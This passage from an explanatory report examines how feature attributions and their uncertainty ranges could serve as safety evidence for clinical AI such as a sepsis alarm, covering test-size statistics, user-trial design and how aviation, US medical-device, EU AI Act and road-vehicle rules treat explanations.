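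They first justified using a neural network. Its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can interpret directly. They then used explanations as evidence in three places.

**Choosing the training data.** Jia and colleagues trained two models, one with and one without patients who had needed the tube reinserted within 48 hours. The models had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed for one test patient, and the model trained with the reinsertion patients was wrong. The researchers estimated which training records had most affected that error. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from reinsertion patients, so the researchers excluded this group from the training data. A single test patient, chosen because the models' predictions differed, is weak support for that decision.

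Average feature attributions across the dataset matched clinical knowledge. The patient's level of sedation and the oxygen setting ranked highest, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence.

The researchers generated three altered versions of one patient's record that reversed the prediction. Each version changed at least five measurements, which the researchers took as a sign that the prediction was robust for that patient. But three examples cannot rule out a smaller change that would reverse it, and the researchers accept that they would need to test many more patients.

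Of these, the average attributions are most like the reasons shown with a sepsis alarm, but they have no uncertainty interval. Two models with similar accuracy had already disagreed about a patient, so checking whether they also ranked the inputs differently would have been useful. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful safety evidence but cannot establish safety on their own.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* shows where similar evidence could go in the documents England's health service already requires. Average SHAP rankings would go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases would help developers verify the model. After release, staff would monitor whether explanations still matched the clinical reasoning experts had approved. The paper's example is a simulated sepsis alarm, so it does not show whether the extra documentation would prevent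 harm.

### A worked argument for a sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital already lists lactate and heart rate as the reasons for a sepsis alarm, and wants to add a range to each attribution. Its top-level claim is that the ranges are safe enough to show to nurses in its emergency department. The safety team identifies two hazards:

- A nurse dismisses a correct alarm because the ranges look wide, and the patient receives antibiotics late.
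- A nurse follows a false alarm because the ranges look narrow, and the patient receives unnecessary treatment while others wait.

Over-reliance and distrust both occur with medical AI in general. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, of which ten described over-reliance or related biases, and others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the system.

Accurate ranges would not remove either hazard, so the argument needs claims about how nurses respond as well as claims about the software.

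| Claim | Supporting evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The team has stated what the interval should contain | A written definition and a test on simulated data with a known answer | A software update changes a setting that controls the width |
| Coverage holds for each patient group and under distribution shift | Separate results by age, ward and laboratory, including later patients | One group has too few patients to test |
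| The explanation is faithful | Changing the top-ranked inputs affects predictions as expected | Two inputs matter only in combination |
| Nurses understand the ranges | Nurses explain them correctly without coaching | Nurses mistake them for a laboratory's normal ranges |
| Decisions are better than with no explanation | A randomized trial with the intended users | Nurses had more time in the trial than on a shift |
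| The hospital detects drift | Regular checks, with a limit at which staff switch the ranges off | Ranges stay narrow while the model gets worse |

The first claim determines how the team tests the second. For example, the team might decide that a range should contain the attribution score from another model trained the same way. It could train 40 models and display the range from the lowest score to the highest. That range should contain the next model's score about 95% of the time (39 ÷ 41), provided the new patients resemble those used in the test.

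An average can hide poor coverage in a small group. If coverage is 97% for nine tenths of patients and 77% for the rest, the overall figure is 95%. The smaller group might be patients with kidney disease, for whom the ranges would miss the true value almost a quarter of the time.

Faithfulness needs its own test, and Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call for measures of both faithfulness and stability. For the sepsis model, the team should change lactate and heart rate together as well as separately. If the team only changes them separately, it could miss an alarm rule that requires both to be abnormal.

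The final defeater is realistic because the power-grid classifier's bands widened only slightly under noise that made half its labels wrong. The hospital would need to monitor the alarms' accuracy as well as the width of the ranges.

The top-level claim also depends on all six claims being true. If the team could assign each a 95% probability, the probability that all six were true would be about 74% for independent claims and could be as low as 70% for dependent ones. A safety team that wants 95% confidence in the top-level claim therefore needs stronger evidence for each of the six.

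### How many cases are enough

The team has to define a failure before it starts counting them. It cannot count every miss as a failure, because a 95% interval should miss its target in 5% of cases. Even a perfectly calibrated display would have only about a 2 in 10 million chance of no misses in 299 cases.

The team might instead call a range misleadingly narrow if it is less than 0.05 wide but a newly trained model ranks a different input first. Suppose it wants to show that this happens in fewer than 1% of alarms. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs this probability to be at most 5%:

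n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the answer is 298.1, so the team needs 299 cases. For p = 0.001, it needs 2,995. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide to pass-or-fail tests, gives the first figure, and the documentation for the Python library `reliability` gives the second.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means software with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. To state a 95% probability that the failure rate is acceptable, the team needs a prior. If that prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, 298 cases are enough.

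A single failure raises the number of tests required. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army report, gives an example in which the number rises from 29 with no failures to 46 with one. For the sepsis display, the same calculation raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473. Even if the display's true failure rate were 0.5%, half the permitted limit, it would have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 cases.

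*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an analysis by Littlewood and Wright that kept the earlier failure and successes in the calculation after the fault was fixed, and assumed that the repair had not made the software more reliable. This approach is more cautious than starting the count again after the repair.

Testing each patient group separately requires many more alarms. If a group accounts for 5% of alarms, finding 299 cases from that group would take about 5,980 alarms.

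### When the cases are not independent

The formula also assumes independent cases, so hourly alarms for the same patient don't each count as a new case. Testing every patient against the same newly trained model would also link the cases, so strictly the team needs to train a new model for each case. Training 299 models may be practical for a small sepsis model but not for a large image classifier.

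Salako and Zhao use a model in which a failure can make another failure more likely. If failures have an overall rate of x and each has a probability λ of being followed by another, the probability of n successes in a row is:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

With x = 0.01 and independent cases, 299 successes have a probability of about 5%. If λ is 0.5, the probability rises to 22%, and the team would need 591 successes to bring it back to 5%. If λ is 0.9, a display with an unacceptable rate would pass the original 299-case test 73% of the time.

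Salako and Zhao developed a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation and found that ignoring them can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. The hospital could reduce the problem by using only one alarm per patient and spreading the cases over several months.

### How a single change can undo the test

Each kind of case must also appear as often in testing as it does in real use, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Suppose the display passes all 299 cases, and the hospital then starts using the alarm in a new clinic. The clinic accounts for 10% of all alarms, and 20% of its ranges are misleadingly narrow because it uses a different blood analyser. The overall failure rate is now at least 2%, twice the limit. Even testing 2,995 earlier cases could have missed the problem, because none of them came from the clinic.

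Changes to the software cause the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, assumes a constant failure rate only for a finalized system in unchanging conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that further training or a new decision threshold can alter the rates. Lee and colleagues point out that outside suppliers sometimes update AI models without notice, so a hospital may not know about such a change.

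Discarding all the old evidence after every change would be expensive. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to keep part of it. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state a few beliefs rather than choose a single prior. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

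In one example, an autonomous vehicle has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessors are 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they are 84.4% confident that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence.

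The ratio of 1,000 to 120 depends on those stated beliefs, so a hospital could not reuse it. The hospital would also need good reason to believe the new clinic was no worse than the old setting, which is hard to argue when the clinic uses unfamiliar equipment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. The safest course after retraining the sepsis model is to repeat the test.

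### Updating confidence while the alarm is in use

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose revising a safety case continuously as a system operates. They attach a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a pass-or-fail threshold, to a claim. For each window of observations with r passes and s failures, they calculate:

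belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Ten passes give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Eight passes and two failures give a belief of 0.67, with disbelief and uncertainty both at 0.17. Windows without failures gradually increase confidence in the safety claim, while any failure immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

The penalty that Herd and colleagues propose deliberately differs from an ordinary Bayesian update. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing. If a Bayesian update added a window of eight passes and two failures to those counts, the estimated success rate would fall only from 0.9562 to 0.9555. If the penalty instead moved a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, belief in the claim would fall to about 0.80.

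The quick response is useful for a safety alarm, but the result is no longer a probability in the usual sense, so a belief of 0.80 does not mean the detector finds 80% of cones. It works better as a signal to investigate, and the thresholds need tuning. Herd and colleagues also assume the windows are independent. They suggest acting only when a drop persists, so that brief fluctuations don't cause repeated reactions.

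The method was tested in a driving simulator, which recorded where every cone was. A hospital has no such record of the correct attribution for a real patient. It could review ten alarms a week and count a failure whenever the range shown was misleadingly narrow compared with the spread of attributions from newly trained models. This would detect growing disagreement between models but miss an error they all shared.

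### A user trial that would count

Testing the claim about better decisions requires a randomized trial with three groups of nurses. The first group would see only the prediction, the second would also see ordinary attributions, and the third would see the prediction and attributions with intervals. Comparing the first two groups would show whether ordinary attributions help, and comparing the second and third would show whether the intervals add any benefit.

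*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a similarly structured experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The 35 neurosurgeons in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could have contributed to their improvement. Assigning each radiologist to only one condition avoids this problem.

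The trial also needs to mix wrong predictions with right ones, so that it can measure how much the wrong ones lower users' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The first ten mammograms came with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, to establish its credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

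Researchers can also plant errors in explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the inputs and their contributions for ten cases without telling the clinicians. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled explanations resembled a rare but plausible case.

For the sepsis trial, the important combinations are correct alarms with wide ranges and false alarms with narrow ones. Each nurse could see 20 correct alarms and 20 false ones, with wide ranges on half of each group and narrow ranges on the other half. The ranges should come from the real software, since invented ones could be unlike those nurses would see at work. The researchers would then weight the results by how often each combination occurs in the hospital.

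Over-reliance would be the share of false alarms that nurses follow, and wrongful dismissal the share of correct alarms that they ignore. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide the trade-off between them. Suppose one alarm in five is correct, as in COMPOSER's tests, and intervals reduce over-reliance from 50% to 40% but raise wrongful dismissal from 5% to 8%. For every 1,000 alarms, nurses would follow 80 fewer false alarms but ignore correct alarms for six more patients with sepsis. Accuracy would improve, but the display could still cause more deaths. The hospital should decide before the trial how large an increase in wrongful dismissal it would accept.

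Detecting that increase would determine the size of the trial. For a standard test with 80% power, the number of independent decisions in each group is about:

7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two rates. Detecting the change in over-reliance requires about 384 decisions per group, and detecting the change in wrongful dismissal requires about 1,055. But decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. With 20 relevant alarms per nurse and a modest correlation of 0.1 between a nurse's decisions, both numbers rise by a factor of 2.9. The trial would then need 56 nurses per group to detect the change in over-reliance and 153 per group, or 459 in total, to detect the change in wrongful dismissal.

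Before the nurses are trained, researchers should ask them what the ranges mean. The nurses should then receive only the training that the hospital plans to give all its staff. Even a well-designed simulation leaves out the interruptions of a real shift, so the hospital would still need a cautious live trial afterwards.

### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

The hospital could spend the same money on testing the alarm itself, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend for medical AI generally. Reviewing several thousand alarms would show how often they were correct and for which patients they failed. The review would also help every nurse who uses the alarm, including those who never read the reasons.

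The model could instead abstain, as COMPOSER does when a patient's record is unlike its stored examples. Abstention can prevent some false alarms without a nurse having to interpret a range. Leaving out the ranges also removes the specific hazards the hospital would otherwise have to test for, and safety engineers generally prefer eliminating a hazard to relying on people to manage it.

However, abstention needs its own safety argument. A rule that withholds too many predictions could miss patients with sepsis. The rule could also stop working if the patients or equipment change, and the 299-case calculation would apply to its failures too.

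The two approaches also share some of the testing. Developers can test the first three claims with stored records and computing time, and use the results to look for unstable or unreasonable explanations before release. Only a bedside display requires the trial with hundreds of nurses. A hospital could start by measuring how often retraining changes the top-ranked reason for an alarm. If the reason changed for only 2% of alarms, ranges would rarely give a nurse useful information, and the trial would be hard to justify.

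## What regulators ask of explanations and uncertainty

Regulators would probably not make the hospital run that trial. The main European and American laws on AI and medical software don't require a range on a feature attribution. The closest wording comes from European aviation guidance, which tells applicants to ensure the "validity" of each explanation. That guidance isn't binding and doesn't describe how to demonstrate validity.

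Most of these texts address uncertainty only in the system's output. A developer can therefore comply with them and still show attributions that would change after retraining.

### Aviation: explanations for engineers and for crews

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper lists numbered objectives for companies seeking approval for a system and gives an anticipated means of compliance for many of these objectives. EASA intends the paper as a basis for later rules.

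EASA's paper separates two audiences, the first of which consists of engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Applicants should identify what each of these groups needs from an explanation, then document their explanation methods. At a minimum, explanations should help these groups connect inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. The examples for image systems include saliency maps and local approximation, the technique behind LIME, but EASA calls them illustrative and expects research to produce better methods.

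The second audience is the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. Explanations for them should be "clear and unambiguous" and should help them judge whether a decision is appropriate. One suggestion is to include the weight the system gave to each factor, which is essentially a feature attribution. These objectives apply once a system helps someone make a decision, for example by recommending a diversion route. A display that only improves a pilot's view of nearby traffic needs no special explanation.

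The timing of an explanation also matters. If a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, the crew should know before it does so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. But according to EASA, a real-time explanation has no benefit in some time-critical situations and can come afterwards. Applicants also have to weigh the detail in an explanation against the mental effort of reading it.

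Several objectives concern uncertainty. The system should be able to indicate its confidence in its output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". The explanation should include this indication "as needed", and training should cover what to do when confidence is low.

All of this is predictive uncertainty. A controller could see that a conflict-detection tool reports 92% confidence that two aircraft will come too close, without learning that equally accurate versions of the tool give different explanations for that prediction.

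The only objective that could cover this disagreement is EXP-17, under which the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA gives no means of compliance for it. Validity could mean that the explanation is faithful to the installed model, that it survives retraining, or that it makes sense to an expert. An applicant could offer a coverage test as evidence, but could also argue that a simple faithfulness test is enough.

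Applicants should provide a way to record the operational data that accident investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including the sequence of inputs and outputs. For a Bayesian controller, a sensible reading of this objective would include recording the sampled weights.

The paper also covers changes after approval. If an applicant moves an approved model to another airport, the objectives on documenting explanation methods, output confidence, monitoring and recording all apply again. This is stricter than letting a hospital reuse a model's old test results at a new clinic.

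EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's subjects and quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation rules. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds systems that operate without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August. That September, EASA (2026) gave aviation authorities a summary of its recent work that listed NPA 2025-07 and the proposed Issue 03 but no final rule.

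The September summary warns that people may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Its principle for AI-based tools would also be useful for explanation software. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on them in safety-related work without such a check. By the same reasoning, a developer who uses a list of attributions as the only evidence that a model is free of bias should first have to show that the attribution software is reliable.

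### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Its authority over a program that advises clinicians can depend partly on how well the program's recommendations are explained. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, certain decision-support software is not a device if, among other conditions, clinicians can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and are not intended to rely primarily on them.

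The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption recommended giving clinicians a plain description of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of its validation. It also recommended telling them about "knowns/unknowns" for the patient, such as missing or corrupted input values. A note that a patient's lactate reading was missing would fit this recommendation, which is the closest the policy comes to addressing uncertainty in an explanation and concerns uncertainty about the inputs. A January 2026 revision relaxed the policy for some software that offers a single recommendation, but did not change the statutory test.

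A feature attribution doesn't obviously meet that test, because it doesn't provide the medical evidence for treating the patient. Adding an uncertainty range wouldn't provide that evidence either, and might encourage the clinician to rely on the software more.

The exemption is unlikely to help the supplier of a sepsis alarm. The 2022 guidance's examples of regulated devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm. A clinician responding to such an alarm has little time to review anything independently.

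FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the main text for software that is a device. In July 2026 it was still a draft marked "not for implementation", and an FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority levels. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, the 67-page draft covers the user interface, risk and data over the product's whole life. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the expected evidence as validation in representative populations, work on bias, and monitoring after release. Most of this evidence concerns how well the device performs, so a supplier could produce much of it without measuring how stable the reasons listed in the device's explanations are.

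Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint transparency principles for machine-learning devices in 2024. These define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" mean that a device can lack an explanation altogether.

The strongest American provision on users' understanding, the FDA's 2016 human-factors guidance, does not mention AI. For devices on which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, it recommends testing the final design with at least 15 people from each group of intended users. If nurses need to read an uncertainty range correctly to respond safely to an alarm, the test should include that task.

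Fifteen people are enough to reveal a common misreading. If 36% of users make the mistake, as with the bracket in the weather-forecast study, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.64¹⁵, or about 99.9%. If only 5% of users make it, the chance is 54%. Fifteen people are also too few to determine whether ranges make nurses dismiss more correct alarms. The hypothetical hospital trial needed 153 nurses per group to test that.

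### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties on providers, who develop high-risk AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm would be a deployer.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect and the circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

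The Act treats accuracy and explanation as separate items, and accuracy means the accuracy of the system. A provider could report a sepsis model's accuracy and mention that the screen shows SHAP scores without disclosing that retraining often changes the top-ranked reason. A strict reader might object that a deployer needs that information to interpret the output properly. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the general wording of Article 13 because no listed item requires the information.

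*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes filling this gap with a card that accompanies an explanation method and describes its limitations. The paper argues that such cards could help providers meet Article 13. Deployers could also use Article 13 information when explaining decisions to the people affected. For a sepsis alarm, the card could state that the displayed range covers only the explainer's sampling uncertainty. The card would be more useful to the hospital's safety team than to a nurse responding to an alarm.

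Article 14, on human oversight, requires a provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly using "the interpretation tools and methods available", and override that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

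Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Even the most effective warning in the skin-lesion experiment had little effect. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the measures that help deployers interpret outputs, but the Act doesn't require users to take part in it, so a provider could satisfy the wording by having experts review the screen.

Article 86 gives certain people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A person may learn that a model's score decided their case but receive no feature attributions, with or without uncertainty ranges.

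The right has limited use in safety-critical settings. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The list includes software that triages emergency patients, but not a sepsis alarm that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### The new dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment postponing them. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the amendment received final approval on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it became Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July.

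Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI in critical infrastructure and the second includes AI in medical devices. A power-grid classifier would face the earlier date if it served as a safety component, and a sepsis alarm would normally face the later one. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

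The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, features that only assist users are no longer automatically high-risk if their failure does not endanger health or safety. A supplier would find it hard to defend describing an explanation panel this way if a misleading range could lead a nurse to dismiss a correct alarm.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly bought time. The extra time could be valuable for explanations, because European standards bodies are still writing the Act's technical standards, and providers that follow them will be legally presumed to comply. If those standards specify how to test an explanation, most providers will probably run that test.

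Articles 13 and 14 apply only indirectly to aircraft and cars. The Act requires the EU to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing safety rules for those products, which is why EASA's proposal refers to them.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems in production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish faster than a full standard. Following it is voluntary.

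ISO sells the full text, but the public summary and list of contents outline the approach. The specification addresses the risk that errors or inadequate outputs from an AI component will cause unsafe vehicle behaviour. Its clauses cover the assurance argument, safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring on the road.

This structure suits explanations that engineers use in review. A team could include attributions from several retrained models in its safety analysis and discuss any disagreement between them. The public material contains no requirement to explain decisions to drivers or to put intervals on explanations, so it provides no basis for attributing either practice to ISO/PAS 8800.

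### How the provisions compare

| Provision | Who should receive an explanation | Must its uncertainty be given? | Must anyone test users' understanding? | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance (EU, not binding) | Engineers, authorities and investigators; crews and controllers when AI supports their decisions | Only confidence in the output; the explanation should be "valid" | Explanations must be comprehensible, but the explanation objectives set no test | Documented methods, monitoring and recorded data; none specified for validity |
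| Medical device rules and guidance (US) | Clinicians, if the software is to qualify for the exemption | No requirement in the statute | Guidance recommends at least 15 people per user group where mistakes could cause serious harm | Validation across patient groups, usability tests and monitoring |
| AI Act (EU, binding but postponed) | Deployers; some people affected by decisions | Accuracy of the system only | No explicit requirement | Technical documentation; compliance with the planned standards |
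| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | No recipient named in the public material | No requirement in the public material | No requirement in the public material | An assurance argument supported by testing, analysis and monitoring |

None of these provisions is known to require intervals on explanations. The CLIX-M checklist comes closer, but it has no legal force.

All four allow intervals. Article 14 does so most clearly, because a display with ranges could be one of the "interpretation tools" that help someone understand an output. EASA's objective on validity gives developers a reason to calculate intervals even if crews never see them.

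EASA indirectly discourages showing uncertainty ranges at the moment of use. It warns that a long explanation loses its value if the user cannot absorb it, and it requires an "unambiguous" form, which would be hard to achieve with a range that many people misread. Under this guidance, a range that a controller can open after an event is easier to justify than one that appears next to an urgent warning.

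### Whether open wording helps or harms

Leaving these rules general is easiest to justify where the methods are immature, and EASA describes explainability as a key area of current research. A rule requiring 95% coverage might have seemed sensible when BayesLIME appeared in 2020, but developers could have met it while showing a narrow range around a poor approximation of the model. To write a detailed rule, regulators would also have to choose which kind of uncertainty matters, and accident investigators and developers often need different kinds.

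Mandatory intervals could also slow people down without improving their decisions, as in the wine experiment. A generally worded requirement lets an engineer leave the intervals out, show them only during review, or make the system withhold a prediction instead.

Critics can point out that the same freedom lets a supplier add an uncertainty range without testing it. The supplier could display a narrow range that leaves out model uncertainty and describe it as an interpretation tool under Article 14. A hospital might reasonably take the range as evidence of reliability, and a review of the alarm's performance might never examine it.

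General duties offer some protection, because a provider of high-risk AI must manage foreseeable risks to health, which include misleading displays. But a regulator would first have to recognize the display as a hazard, and it would have little basis for deciding how much testing was enough. Suppliers that tested their displays carefully would bear the cost without any clear advantage in approval.

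The critics' case is stronger for displays that people use while making decisions. Flexibility is easier to justify in engineering review, where specialists can question a method and repeat the analysis. A rule could reflect this difference by applying only to suppliers that choose to show operators an interval. They would have to state which uncertainty the interval covers and provide evidence that the intended users read it correctly. The obvious places for such a rule are the unfinished European standards and the means of compliance that EXP-17 still lacks.
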